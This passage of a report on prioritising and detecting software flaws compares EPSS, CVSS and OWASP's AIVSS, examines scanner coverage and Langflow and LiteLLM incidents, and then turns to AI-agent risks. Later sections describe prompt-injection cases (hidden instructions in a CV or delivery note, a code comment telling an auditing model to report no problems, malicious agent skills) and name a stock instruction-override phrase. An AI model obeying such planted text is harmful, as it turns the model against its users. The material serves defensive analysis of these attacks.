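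The open server is missing from five of the six rows because it has no CVE that a program could use to look up the other data. Fenmoor could assign the finding an internal number and severity, but the software might then treat the missing EPSS score as zero and put the server at the bottom of the ranking. A safer design would keep such findings in a separate queue for a person to assess.

### What the arithmetic assumes

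Teams often want to go further and calculate one figure for risk. Several of the usual calculations have no clear meaning.

EPSS is a real probability, but of an attack somewhere in the world. To estimate Fenmoor's own risk, someone would have to multiply it by the chance that an attack on that flaw reaches and succeeds at Fenmoor, which no feed supplies. Suppose that chance is 20% for the exposed gateway and 1% for Langflow, both invented figures:

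```
LiteLLM    0.8942 × 0.20 = 17.9%
Langflow   0.9984 × 0.01 =  1.0%
```

The order is now the reverse of the EPSS order, and the invented figures account for almost all of the difference.

Another common calculation multiplies severity by probability. CVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Suppose flaw A scores 9 with a 25% chance of exploitation and flaw B scores 5 with a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 2.25 for A and 2.5 for B, so B comes first. Squaring the severity scores preserves their order but changes the products to 20.25 for A and 12.5 for B, so A comes first.

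Teams also combine the EPSS scores of several flaws on one machine to estimate the chance that attackers will use at least one:

```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

Expel lists 89.42% and 83.01% for the two LiteLLM flaws in the graph above, so the formula gives 98.2%. This is correct only if the two are independent, and they probably aren't. The two flaws affect mostly the same LiteLLM versions, and someone searching the internet for LiteLLM servers might well try both. If attackers used the less likely flaw only when they also used the other, the true figure would be 89.42%.

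The assumption that flaws are exploited independently matters more when the probabilities are small. If a hundred flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one is exploited is 63% under independence, but it could be as low as 1% if attackers would use either all of them or none.

Hellsten and colleagues use a version of the formula to stretch a 30-day score to a year, and describe their assumption that the score stays constant as naive:

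```
one year = 1 − (1 − 30-day score)^(365/30)
```

For example, Thrunt's *BerriAI LiteLLM Command Injection Vulnerability* (2026) records a score of 4.1% for CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June, the day CISA listed the flaw as already exploited. The formula converts that score into a probability of about 40% for the year. By about August, Expel listed a probability of 83% for the next 30 days alone.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

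OWASP is developing a severity score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*) and was still current in mid-2026. The score is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act by itself. A database flaw in a reporting tool might expose data, while an agent with the same flaw might also read the data and email it to a competitor.

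An assessor starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and rates the agent on ten factors, each 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP combines them like this:

```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

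In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal through conversation until it gives inaccurate results. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does little direct damage. The assistant gets the maximum score for relying on natural language, using broad context, behaving unpredictably, being hard to audit, keeping long-term memory and changing its own goals. It gets half the maximum for acting without approval and zero for using tools, changing identity or working with other agents.

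```
sum of factors = 6 × 1 + 0.5 = 6.5
uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98
AIVSS  = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08 → 7.1
```

That moves the problem from "low" to "high". For an uplift this large, OWASP recommends limiting what the agent can do, because a software patch would leave most of the risk in place. The example has no CVE, so this method could also score weaknesses in Fenmoor's agent that never appear in a catalogue.

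An older version of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* multiplied nine AI-related ratings together, where 0 meant no known weakness and 1 meant a severe one. Starlog, an anonymous technology site, criticized this because one low rating would sharply reduce the whole result. A system with eight ratings of 1 and one of 0 would get zero for the AI part of its score. Version 0.8 avoids this by adding the factors.

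The new formula also has a drawback, because it moves every score part of the way towards 10, and 63% of the way in the example above. Without better protection, even a trivial weakness in that assistant would score at least 6.3. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores all fall between 7.1 and 10.0. Seven are critical under AIVSS, compared with three under CVSS.

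The uplift hardly changes the order of findings in OWASP's own examples, although OWASP warns that it can do so substantially. It separates two tied findings and reverses only one other pair, whose scores differ by about 0.06 before rounding. Most of the factors describe the agent rather than the flaw, so flaws in the same agent will often get similar factor ratings and stay in their CVSS order.

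The mitigation factor can outweigh everything else, because strong protection caps the score at 6.7, which is only "medium". With that protection, OWASP's example of an agent misusing its tools would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, below its CVSS score of 9.4, which OWASP describes as the floor. Evidence of attacks has little effect on the score, since moving from a demonstration to real attacks raises the multiplier by only 0.03.

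OWASP acknowledges some of these limits. It says the designers agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value, to be adjusted once organisations report how well their protections work. It also says AIVSS scores are ordinal, so teams shouldn't average them or treat the difference between a 9.4 and a 9.7 as meaningful. But the formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores, which are also ordinal. Using the severity bands is reasonable if the assessor also records the ten ratings so that someone else can check them.

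### Which ranking catches more exploited flaws?

The fairest way to compare rankings is to select the same number of flaws from each and count how many are exploited. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared CVSS and EPSS this way in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after it entered the NVD, selected the top 5% under each method, and counted how many of those flaws were added to KEV in the following 180 days.

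| Flaws published | Flaws considered | Chosen by each method | Later joined KEV | CVSS caught | EPSS caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 (could be 3 to 9) | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 (could be 1 to 5) | 3 |

The CVSS results are given as ranges because many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but the CVSS selection had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to those published earliest, but another tie-breaking rule could have caught between three and nine exploited flaws. EPSS did better than CVSS in 2025 under any such rule. In early 2026, which one did better depends on how ties are broken, and 11 exploited flaws are too few for a firm conclusion.

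A team following EPSS in 2025 would have examined about 120 flaws for each one that later joined KEV, compared with 384 for a team following CVSS. The rate was higher at the top of the EPSS list, where the first 384 flaws included eight of the 16, or one in 48.

Examining all 3,570 flaws on the two lists would have caught 19 of the 40 exploited flaws in 2025. Doubling the EPSS list to 3,837 flaws would have caught 20, so adding CVSS's choices helped about as much as extending the EPSS list.

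A flaw in the agent platform n8n, CVE-2025-68613, shows how a ranking can go wrong over time. A week after publication it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS score of 3.5%, and it was on both methods' lists. By day 30 the NVD had added its own CVSS score of 8.8, which replaced the 9.9 under Martinuz and Ceravolo's rules, so the flaw dropped off the CVSS list. Over the same period its EPSS score rose to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 11 March 2026.

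The 30-day wait leaves out the flaws attackers use fastest, because 92 of the 2025 flaws were already in KEV by then. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test at seven days, EPSS still led, catching 23 of 60 against 14. But each method caught ten of the 22 flaws that joined KEV between day 8 and day 30, so EPSS offered no advantage where speed mattered most. The test used version 4 of EPSS, so version 5 could do better.

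KEV also omits some of the flaws that attackers exploit. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 CVEs in CISA's list and 4,599 in VulnCheck's. Attackers may have exploited some of the flaws that count as wasted effort in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, even though those flaws weren't on CISA's list.

Shimizu and Hashimoto report much better results for their combined rule. About 9.1% of the flaws it chose had been exploited, and it caught 85.6% of all the exploited flaws in their data. They used vendors' reports to identify which flaws had been exploited, and took all the EPSS scores and KEV entries on one date. Attackers had probably already used some of the flaws by then, which would have raised those flaws' scores or put them in KEV. That makes the rule look better at predicting attacks than it would be for a team deciding about a new flaw.

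A 2025 study by Koscinski and colleagues, summarised by Hellsten and colleagues, compared how four methods ranked 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws made all four top-100 lists. Random lists would have shared about 0.5 flaws on average, so the methods agree a little more than chance. Of the flaws that later joined KEV, more than 22% had no EPSS score beforehand and only 19.9% had ever scored above 50%, so a team that waited for a high score would have missed most of them.

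Hellsten and colleagues conclude that a combined score may work better than any single one. Disagreement between methods isn't enough to show that, since the average of a good ranking and a poor one can be worse than the good one alone. A combined score would have to pass the same test as the others, with the same workload and only the data available at the time. All of these studies also began with lists of CVEs, so none could have counted an open Ollama server as a miss.

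## How many known flaws do scanners miss, and how late do detections and fixes arrive?

Every ranking of findings depends on what the scanner reported, so a flaw that Fenmoor's scanner has no check for won't appear in the list, however dangerous it is. Checks also take time to write, and the fixes they recommend can arrive even later.

### Expel's count of checks

Scanner coverage is the share of a given set of known flaws that a scanner has checks for. In 2026, Expel measured it for the scanners of three security companies, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7. It looked in each scanner for a published identifier for each of the 33 flaws it had profiled in ten AI products.

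| Product | Flaws | Checks found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 6 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Ollama | 3 | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| LiteLLM | 3 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| n8n | 3 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Claude, Gradio, LangChain and OpenClaw | 3 each | 4 of 9 each | 44% each |
| Flowise | 3 | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 3 | 2 of 9 | 22% |

Expel published only the percentages, and the third column is calculated from them. Most products have nine possible checks (three flaws in three scanners), so a single check changes the result by 11 percentage points. Expel's text gives 89% for LiteLLM and 66% for n8n, which contradicts its table. Those figures would mean eight and six checks out of nine, so one wrong cell for each product could explain the difference. One of the three flaws listed for LiteLLM is in Trivy instead.

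The table adds up to 62 of 99 possible checks, or 63%, close to the 60% in Expel's summary. Coverage falls to 54% without Langflow, which has full coverage and twice as many flaws as any other product. The table includes only 33 of the 770 CVEs that Expel tracks in these products. Coverage of the other 737 is probably lower, because Expel picked the most prominent flaws and thinks scanner companies hurry to cover those that get attention.

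Expel's figures for CISA's KEV list fit that explanation. Expel reports 94% coverage for 11 AI-related flaws on the list, which would be 31 of 33 checks. Nine of those 11 are also in the table above, and the table's other 24 flaws have 37 of 72 checks, about half. But six of the 11 are in Langflow, so much of the difference could come from one well-covered product. Expel's list also omits CVE-2025-68613, an n8n flaw that CISA had added to KEV in March.

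The type of software may matter too. The three Hugging Face flaws are in three code libraries, which a scanner has to find inside other programs, while Langflow and Ollama are servers that answer requests over a network. But Flowise is also a server, and it has only three checks.

Fenmoor can't tell from a pooled percentage how well its own scanner would do. Flowise's 33% could mean that one company covers all three flaws and the other two cover none, or that each covers one, so a customer's scanner might cover all three, one or none.

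Expel probably missed some checks. For Tenable, it counted only the family of Nessus checks labelled "artificial intelligence", although it acknowledges that Tenable's web, cloud and container products also cover AI flaws. Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers outside its customer console. Expel's article includes no response from the three companies.

A published identifier also doesn't prove that the check works. To find that out, someone has to run the scanner on a system with a known flaw.

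### Tests with planted flaws

Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, tested scanners for Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across a group of machines. Teams use text files to tell Kubernetes what to run, and a wrong setting in one of these files can give a container far too much power. The tested scanners read the files before anything runs.

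The researchers collected 79 recommendations from published security guides and their own experience. For each one, they wrote at least one file that was safe except for a single deliberate mistake. Some mistakes can take several forms, so the set had 241 files. Ten scanners, all free or with a free component, then checked the files with their default settings. A scanner got credit for a mistake if it pointed to the changed setting in at least one of that mistake's forms.

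| Scanner | Built-in rules | Mistakes found | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 43 of 79 | Nearly all |
| Trivy | 169 | 42 of 79 | Nearly all |
| Polaris | 44 | 41 of 79 | About 68% |
| Kubescape | 262 | 34 of 79 | About 55% |
| Kubesec | 22 | 19 of 79 | Nearly all |

The best scanner found 54% of the planted mistakes. Kubescape had the most rules but found fewer mistakes than Polaris, which had about a sixth as many rules. A scanner's rule count is therefore a poor predictor of how many mistakes it will find.

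The last column doesn't appear in the paper. Krieger and colleagues published an F1 score for each scanner, which combines coverage with precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Someone who knows the F1 score and the coverage can work back to the precision:

```
F1        = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)
precision = F1 × coverage / (2 × coverage − F1)

Polaris:    0.589 × 0.519 / (2 × 0.519 − 0.589) = 0.68
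```

Polaris found nearly as many mistakes as KICS, but about a third of its alerts pointed to the wrong setting. Some of those alerts may still have been reasonable advice, because the test counted every alert about another setting as an error.

The scanners did worst on network rules, where none found more than two of the five planted mistakes. They also did badly on permissions, the rules for what each user or program may do. KICS found 12 of the 26 planted permission mistakes, and no other scanner found more than ten. Krieger and colleagues recommend using several scanners to fill such gaps, but scanners rate severity differently, which makes their combined results harder to rank. After the researchers converted the ratings to one scale, the same missing setting scored 0.1 with one scanner and 9.5 with another.

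These results don't transfer directly to scanners that look for CVEs in AI servers, but the method would. A tester could install a vulnerable and a fixed copy of the software for each of Expel's 33 flaws, then run all three scanners on both copies, with and without a login. That would give 396 results and reveal any false alarms on the fixed copies. One version of Langflow would be especially useful to test, because scanner companies relied on wrong information about it.

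### Langflow in March and April 2026

CVE-2026-33017 is the Langflow flaw that lets a visitor run code through the feature for sharing public workflows.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | GitHub advisory | 0 |
| 18 March | First recorded attack | 1 |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV | 8 |
| 26 March | First Nessus check | 9 |
| 27 March | Tenable's web check, with the wrong version limit | 10 |
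| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies | 22 |
| 9 April | Rapid7's check | 23 |
| 13 April | Langflow announces version 1.9 | 27 |
| 23 June | New CVE for the same feature | 98 |

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack on its decoy servers to 16:04 UTC on 18 March, 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory was published. Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory appeared, so attackers may have reached other servers sooner. Nobody had published attack code on GitHub by then, but the advisory named the vulnerable web address and explained how attackers could inject code, which was enough for them to write their own attack.

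Four of the six IP addresses that attacked in the first 48 hours sent the same test, using the free scanner Nuclei. Sysdig thinks one person probably controlled all four. Nuclei's public collection had no test for this flaw, so someone had written one privately, eight days before Tenable published its check. About 25 hours after the advisory, a more capable attacker was copying the server's environment variables, where Langflow installations often keep passwords and keys.

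CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April to act on the Langflow flaw, according to GCVE (2026). But the agencies had no safe official release to install. Langflow's release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and both NVD and GitHub's database listed that version as safe. The maintainers' advisory, however, listed 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and it wasn't out yet.

In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), of the software security company JFrog, tested whether Langflow 1.8.2 was vulnerable by attacking it. They installed one copy from the Python package registry and another from the official container image, and an already public demonstration of the attack worked on both. They reported this to the maintainers, who confirmed that 1.8.2 was vulnerable and had GitHub's database corrected. Only a nightly build, an automatic test release that few companies would want to run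 in daily work, resisted the attack.

Engelberg and Ouzan published their results on 26 March. Tenable's *Langflow &lt; 1.9.0 RCE (GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx)* (2026), a Nessus check published the same day, correctly treated versions before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. The next day, Tenable added a check called *Langflow &lt; 1.8.2 Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026) to its separate web scanner, advising customers to upgrade to 1.8.2. As of 20 April, Tenable had not corrected that check.

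If Fenmoor had been running Langflow 1.8.0 that March and had followed the web scanner's advice, a second web scan would have shown the flaw as gone, while Nessus would have reported it on the same server. A coverage count like Expel's would credit both checks equally if it included Tenable's web scanner. Qualys also listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version, although it told customers to upgrade to 1.9.0.

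Tenable didn't add detection over the web until 3 April, so the first Nessus check probably needed a login or a sensor on the machine. Tenable's *Langflow Detection* (2026), also published on 26 March, lists the Langflow package on machines that Nessus can inspect from the inside. A team that scanned only over the network could have waited another week for a Nessus finding.

Rapid7 (2026) added its check on 9 April, a day after the federal deadline. Langflow (2026) announced version 1.9 four days later, though the package may have appeared slightly earlier. The announcement describes a new assistant and other features but doesn't mention the flaw, so it gave readers no reason to upgrade quickly.

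Version 1.9.0 was still vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-48519 Detail* (2026) describes another flaw that allowed code to be run through the same public-workflow feature. Langflow fixed it in 1.9.2. The first fix may have been incomplete, although NVD doesn't connect the two flaws. A scanner that checked only for the March flaw would have passed a server running 1.9.0.

Another Langflow flaw took longer to get a Nessus check. Tenable's *Langflow &lt; 1.7.0 CORS Misconfiguration Account Takeover and RCE (CVE-2025-34291)* (2026) dates from 28 May, a week after CISA listed the flaw as exploited and 125 days after VulnCheck did. In both cases the check came soon after CISA's KEV entry. Two flaws are too few to establish a pattern, but a firm that follows only its scanner's findings could learn of flaws late because of CISA's delays as well as the scanner company's.

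### What a firm could do before the fix

The delays overlap, so adding them all together would exaggerate how long a server stays vulnerable. A firm can look for affected servers while it waits for a fix. If it relies on its scanner and waits for an official release, a rough estimate is:

```
days open = later of (check + wait for next scan) and (fix) + days to install

Tenable:    later of (9 + 7) and 27, plus 20 = 47
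Rapid7:     later of (23 + 7) and 27, plus 20 = 50
```

This assumes that the firm scans weekly and takes 20 days to install an update, which Sysdig gives as the median for organisations. Tenable released its check two weeks before Rapid7 did, but this shortens the total by only three days because both companies' customers had to wait for Langflow to release an update.

The earlier check is far more useful to a firm that acts before the release. Sysdig recommended blocking the vulnerable web address or switching off public workflows, and a firm could do either on the day it found the server. Fenmoor wouldn't need a scanner for this because it has only three downloaded products. Someone could subscribe to their security advisories and compare each new advisory with the asset register.

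Settings also affected how easy the attack was. The flaw requires a public workflow, but Langflow's default settings log every visitor in automatically, which Qualys says lets an attacker create one. The route from an office computer to Fenmoor's Langflow machine therefore disappears only if the firm has no public workflows and has switched off automatic login. Expel says that switching off automatic login and requiring credentials closes the gap, but by Qualys's account that wouldn't protect an installation that already shares a workflow.

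Tenable published a check for this setting on 2 April. *Langflow Unauthenticated Access* (2026) rates an open installation as critical even though the problem has no CVE. The owner can fix it by changing the setting and the administrator's password, without waiting for a new version.

### How quickly owners install updates

Owners often install fixes long after they become available. The median n8n server in Censys's study was 103 releases behind. Those releases span only about four months, because n8n publishes almost one a day. That is still a long time for a product in which researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in about nine months.

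Censys tracked upgrades more closely for four older, non-AI products, including Cleo's software for transferring files between companies. Hinton reports that in a typical month before late October 2024, 1.9% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had moved to a newer version. After Cleo disclosed a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%. A second fix and reports of attacks followed, and by January 63% had upgraded.

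Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software automatically, showed a different pattern. Pogorelec reports that between 5% and 9% of Jenkins servers upgraded each month, with little change when someone disclosed a flaw. If every server were equally likely to upgrade in any month, these rates would give:

```
share upgraded after a year = 1 − (1 − monthly rate)^12

Cleo, before the flaw      1.9% a month    21%
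Jenkins, lowest rate       5% a month      46%
Jenkins, highest rate      9% a month      68%
```

Real servers differ in how likely they are to upgrade. For all four products, the share of servers running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less over more than two years. Censys thinks the owners have probably abandoned these servers. The upgrade rates also exclude servers that disappeared from the scans, and owners may have switched some of those off because of the flaw.

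Censys's data can't show exactly what persuaded Cleo's customers to act. Hinton links the first jump to the disclosure, while Pogorelec mentions CISA's listing and a ransomware gang's claims of responsibility. Disclosures alone had little effect on Jenkins upgrades, so news of attacks may have mattered more to Cleo's customers.

Any sensible ranking would have put the Cleo flaw near the top once attackers were using it, but by January 37% of the servers Censys could still see had not moved to a newer version. A better score would have done little to help their owners. Someone with the right authority has to switch off an abandoned server, and Fenmoor has the same problem with the agent whose contractor has left.

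The test by Martinuz and Ceravolo can be used to compare the effects of repair and ranking. In their 2025 group, EPSS selected 16 flaws that were later added to KEV, while CVSS selected five for the same amount of work. If a firm with all of these flaws used EPSS and fixed 38.4% of its selection on time, Cleo's best monthly rate, it would fix about six of the 16. That is only one more than a firm that used CVSS and fixed everything it selected. At a rate of 1.9%, it would probably fix none. A firm choosing between scoring methods should therefore first check how many of its most urgent findings it fixes by the deadline.

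### The LiteLLM compromise

Installing every new release immediately is risky too. In March 2026, attackers compromised the LiteLLM package. According to Sysdig, this was part of a campaign in which the group TeamPCP attacked Trivy, then the security company Checkmarx, then LiteLLM and others over more than 12 days. Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS are the two scanners that found the most mistakes in the Kubernetes test.

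Trivy offers a ready-made step that developers add to their automated builds to run a security scan on every new version of their software. Each release of this step has a tag, such as a version number, that points to a particular copy of the code. The attackers changed where 76 of the 77 tags pointed, so a project that had used the same trusted version for months could have received different code under the same number. A scanner that compares version numbers cannot detect such a change.

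On 25 March, Tencent released a version of AI-Infra-Guard that detects the LiteLLM attack. On 26 March, CISA added CVE-2026-33634 to KEV. That entry covers the malicious code in Trivy, so a firm that searched KEV for "LiteLLM" could have missed the connection.

No catalogue could have warned the first people to install the malicious LiteLLM code, because the attack begins at installation and a catalogue can list a malicious release only after someone has noticed and reported it. By then, the attacker may already have copied some users' keys. For the SQL injection flaw in April, by contrast, LiteLLM's developers published a fix and an advisory before the first recorded attack, so a firm that upgraded on the day of the advisory would have avoided it.

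A check released afterwards still helps find machines that installed the bad version. Besides removing the package, Fenmoor would have to replace every provider key in its gateway and look for signs that someone had used the old ones.

Expel recommends pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each package and the hash of its files. If an attacker changes the code behind an old version number, the hash no longer matches and the installation stops. Pinning also prevents a program from automatically installing a malicious new release. But it doesn't show whether a new release is safe when Fenmoor chooses to upgrade.

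Waiting a week or two before installing new releases would give other people time to discover malicious code. But attackers were using the Langflow flaw within a day, so a fixed waiting period could do more harm than good. Fenmoor could keep the delay for ordinary releases and skip it when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are using. The confusion over Langflow 1.8.2 showed why it matters to check the maintainers' own advisory first.

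### Flaws in the scanners

The Trivy attack was effective partly because security tools have so much access. A scanner that logs in to machines may store an administrator's password for each one. AI-Infra-Guard can also hold a key to a language model, which it needs for some of its tests. Its reports list a firm's weak points, which would save an intruder much work.

AI-Infra-Guard lacks a login and, like the products it scans, has CVEs. GCVE's *Tencent AI-Infra-Guard 4.0* lists CVE-2026-5585, a flaw in the part that shows the details of scanning tasks. The flaw lets someone obtain information over the network and scores 5.3, or medium severity. According to the April 2026 entry, a working attack was public and Tencent had not replied to the person who reported the flaw. The flaw has a CPE name, so another company's scanner could find it if Fenmoor included the machine running AI-Infra-Guard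 in its scans.

OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the part of AI-Infra-Guard that examines add-ons for AI agents. A malicious add-on could avoid the analysis and get a safe verdict, which might lead a user to install it. This part of the scanner appears to be the one that caught 99.7% of malicious add-ons in Tencent's own test, but that result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test set. The scanner's code is public, so an attacker can study it and look for something it doesn't examine.

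OSV's entry for this flaw also has confusing version information. The part that software can match lists only version 4.6.0 as affected, while an unresolved part lists 4.5.2 as fixed. A scanner using the entry would report the flaw in 4.6.0 but not in older versions. Fenmoor would have to ask Tencent which release is safe to install.

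## Which risks can no vulnerability catalogue reveal?

Suppose Fenmoor has updated LiteLLM, Langflow and Ollama to versions with no published flaws, access to Ollama requires a password, and the scanner's report is empty. The firm would still have an agent with too much access, documents that can contain instructions from strangers, and a hosted model that can change without notice.

The agent answers questions about shipments, so it needs to read only one customer's bookings at a time. But suppose the contractor gave its MCP server a database account that can read every customer's record and change bookings. The software works as the contractor intended, so there is no flaw to publish. Whether the access is excessive depends on what Fenmoor wants the agent to do, which no outside catalogue can record.

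The agent also reads text from outsiders, such as customers' messages and hauliers' delivery notes, and any of it could contain a prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The article contrasts this with SQL injection, the mistake behind the LiteLLM flaw. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the outside data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model, however, receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

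A provider can change a hosted model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documents of nine providers. Only five documented a model name that customers could tie to one unchanging version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. One person scored the providers, so borderline scores are uncertain, but Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before reporting that no provider met a criterion.

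A model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that hosts choose settings such as default instructions and the randomness of replies, usually without documenting them. A customer can look for changes by regularly sending the same prompts and comparing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that this can detect a single step of extra training. However, only 23% of the model services its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities. Fenmoor would also learn from an alarm only that something had changed, not whether the agent had become easier to manipulate.

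### Four classes of evidence

Yang and colleagues at Tencent explain why a CVE scanner misses such risks by sorting evidence into four classes.

| Class | What shows that the risk exists | Example at Fenmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A known pattern, such as a version number | The gateway reports LiteLLM 1.83.4 |
| Semantic | The meaning of code or text | The MCP server's code pastes a customer's name into a database command |
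| Behavioural | What the running system does when someone interacts with it | The agent obeys an instruction in a delivery note |
| Statistical | Results over many attempts | The hosted model gives in to a certain share of attacks |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no scanner relying on one method can cover all four classes. This is plainly true of matching rules against version numbers, because LiteLLM's version can't show whether the agent will obey instructions in a delivery note. It is less clear for language models, because Yang and colleagues accept that a more powerful method can also do the simpler jobs, though more slowly, at higher cost and with less repeatable results. A program built on a language model could ask Ollama for its version, read the MCP server's code, talk to the agent, and repeat an attack a thousand times. Tencent's tool, AI-Infra-Guard, already uses language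 models for every class except signatures. The main reasons to use several methods are therefore cost and reliability.

The argument also favours tools that combine several methods, such as the one Tencent makes. Tencent's report compares that tool, AI-Infra-Guard, with nine others in a table whose columns Tencent chose, and only AI-Infra-Guard gets full marks in every column. One column is for checking agent skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a task. According to the report, none of the other nine tools does this. But the report's bibliography lists one of them, called Invariant MCP-Scan in the table, as a scanner for "AI agents, MCP servers and agent skills". The comparison also leaves out skill scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA that were already available.

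The four classes still help decide what a test can establish, though they fit the problem of excessive access less well. A program can list the records the MCP server's database account is allowed to open, but someone at Fenmoor has to decide which ones it should be allowed to open.

### Using a language model to read code

No catalogue lists the contractor's MCP server, but a language model can read its code. AI-Infra-Guard does this in three stages. The model first works out what the project does. It then looks for ten kinds of problem, including commands built from outside input, passwords stored in the code, and tool descriptions that mislead the agent. Finally, it rechecks its findings and discards the weak ones. A large part of the model's instructions covers what not to report, because language models tend to report too much.

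If the code isn't available, the auditor can connect to the running server, read the tools' names and descriptions, and call them with test inputs. The auditor counts only the tools' responses as evidence, because it wrote the malicious inputs itself. For example, database records returned after an attempted SQL injection would show that the attack worked.

Fenmoor would have to allow for two limits. The auditor has instructions to ignore flaws that an attacker can't trigger over a network, so it could miss one that matters after a break-in. The code could also contain a comment or other message telling the auditor to report no problems. Tencent instructs the model to treat everything it reads as data, but David C's argument applies to this model too. Yang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the MCP auditor.

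Researchers have tested language models more thoroughly on agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows using its own permissions. A single sentence telling the agent to upload a file can do harm without any malicious code. Fenmoor might download a skill that turns delivery notes into invoices and want to check it before using it.

### The SkillSecurer comparison

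Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, compared their own scanner with those from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on 345 skills, each with a malicious change in a known place. Of these, 165 came from an existing collection, Skill-Inject. A language model made the other 180 by adding nine kinds of attack, one at a time, to each of 20 skills. Every scanner ran with Claude Sonnet 5, and the Cisco and NVIDIA scanners also ran without a model.

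The team knew where each attack was, so it could tell whether a scanner had found the attack or flagged the skill for another reason. The costs below are the total model charges divided by 345.

| Scanner | Flagged the skill (Skill-Inject) | Found the attack (Skill-Inject) | Found the attack (generated set) | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, no model | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.2% | None |
| NVIDIA, no model | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% | 25.0–26.1% | None |
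| Cisco | 100% | 78.8–79.4% | 93.9% | 6 cents |
| NVIDIA | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 14 cents |
| Tencent | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% | 53.9–93.9% | 15 cents |
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8 cents |

Without a model, Cisco's scanner caught only one of the 165 Skill-Inject attacks, and that one contained a stock phrase telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. With Claude, it flagged every skill but identified the actual attack in only about four out of five. Someone who fixed only what it reported could leave the attack in place. Tencent's ranges are wide because its reports were often too general to match to a particular change.

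SkillSecurer's perfect score partly reflects how it was tested. Mecca and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5 for it because that model did best on the same 165 Skill-Inject skills. They also judged the rival scanners differently, using another language model to decide whether each report matched the attack. Human reviewers agreed with that model in 52 of 64 cases, and ten of the 12 disagreements concerned Tencent's scanner. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer found 91.7% of the generated attacks and 97.0% of the Skill-Inject ones, still more than its rivals.

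Every skill in the comparison contained an attack, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 100% for flagging. Mecca and colleagues measured false alarms only for their own tool, using 130 skills that were probably safe. The tool flagged 45 of these skills (34.6%) and reported 87 findings. Reviewers confirmed 74 findings as real weaknesses, though not deliberate attacks, and rejected the other 13 (14.9% of the findings).

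Mecca and colleagues compare that 14.9%, which is the share of findings that reviewers rejected, with false-alarm rates of 42.4% for NVIDIA's scanner and 84.0% for Cisco's, taken from a benchmark that Tencent helped to create. A false-positive rate is normally the share of safe skills that a scanner flags, so the more comparable figure is 34.6%. Reviewers might also have confirmed some of the rival scanners' alarms if they had checked them in the same way.

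### How often do skill scanners raise false alarms?

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They work mainly at two US universities and sell none of the tools. They tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 safe skills. The table shows some of the results for the same three companies.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Safe skills flagged |
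|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | None | 36.1% | 12.0% |
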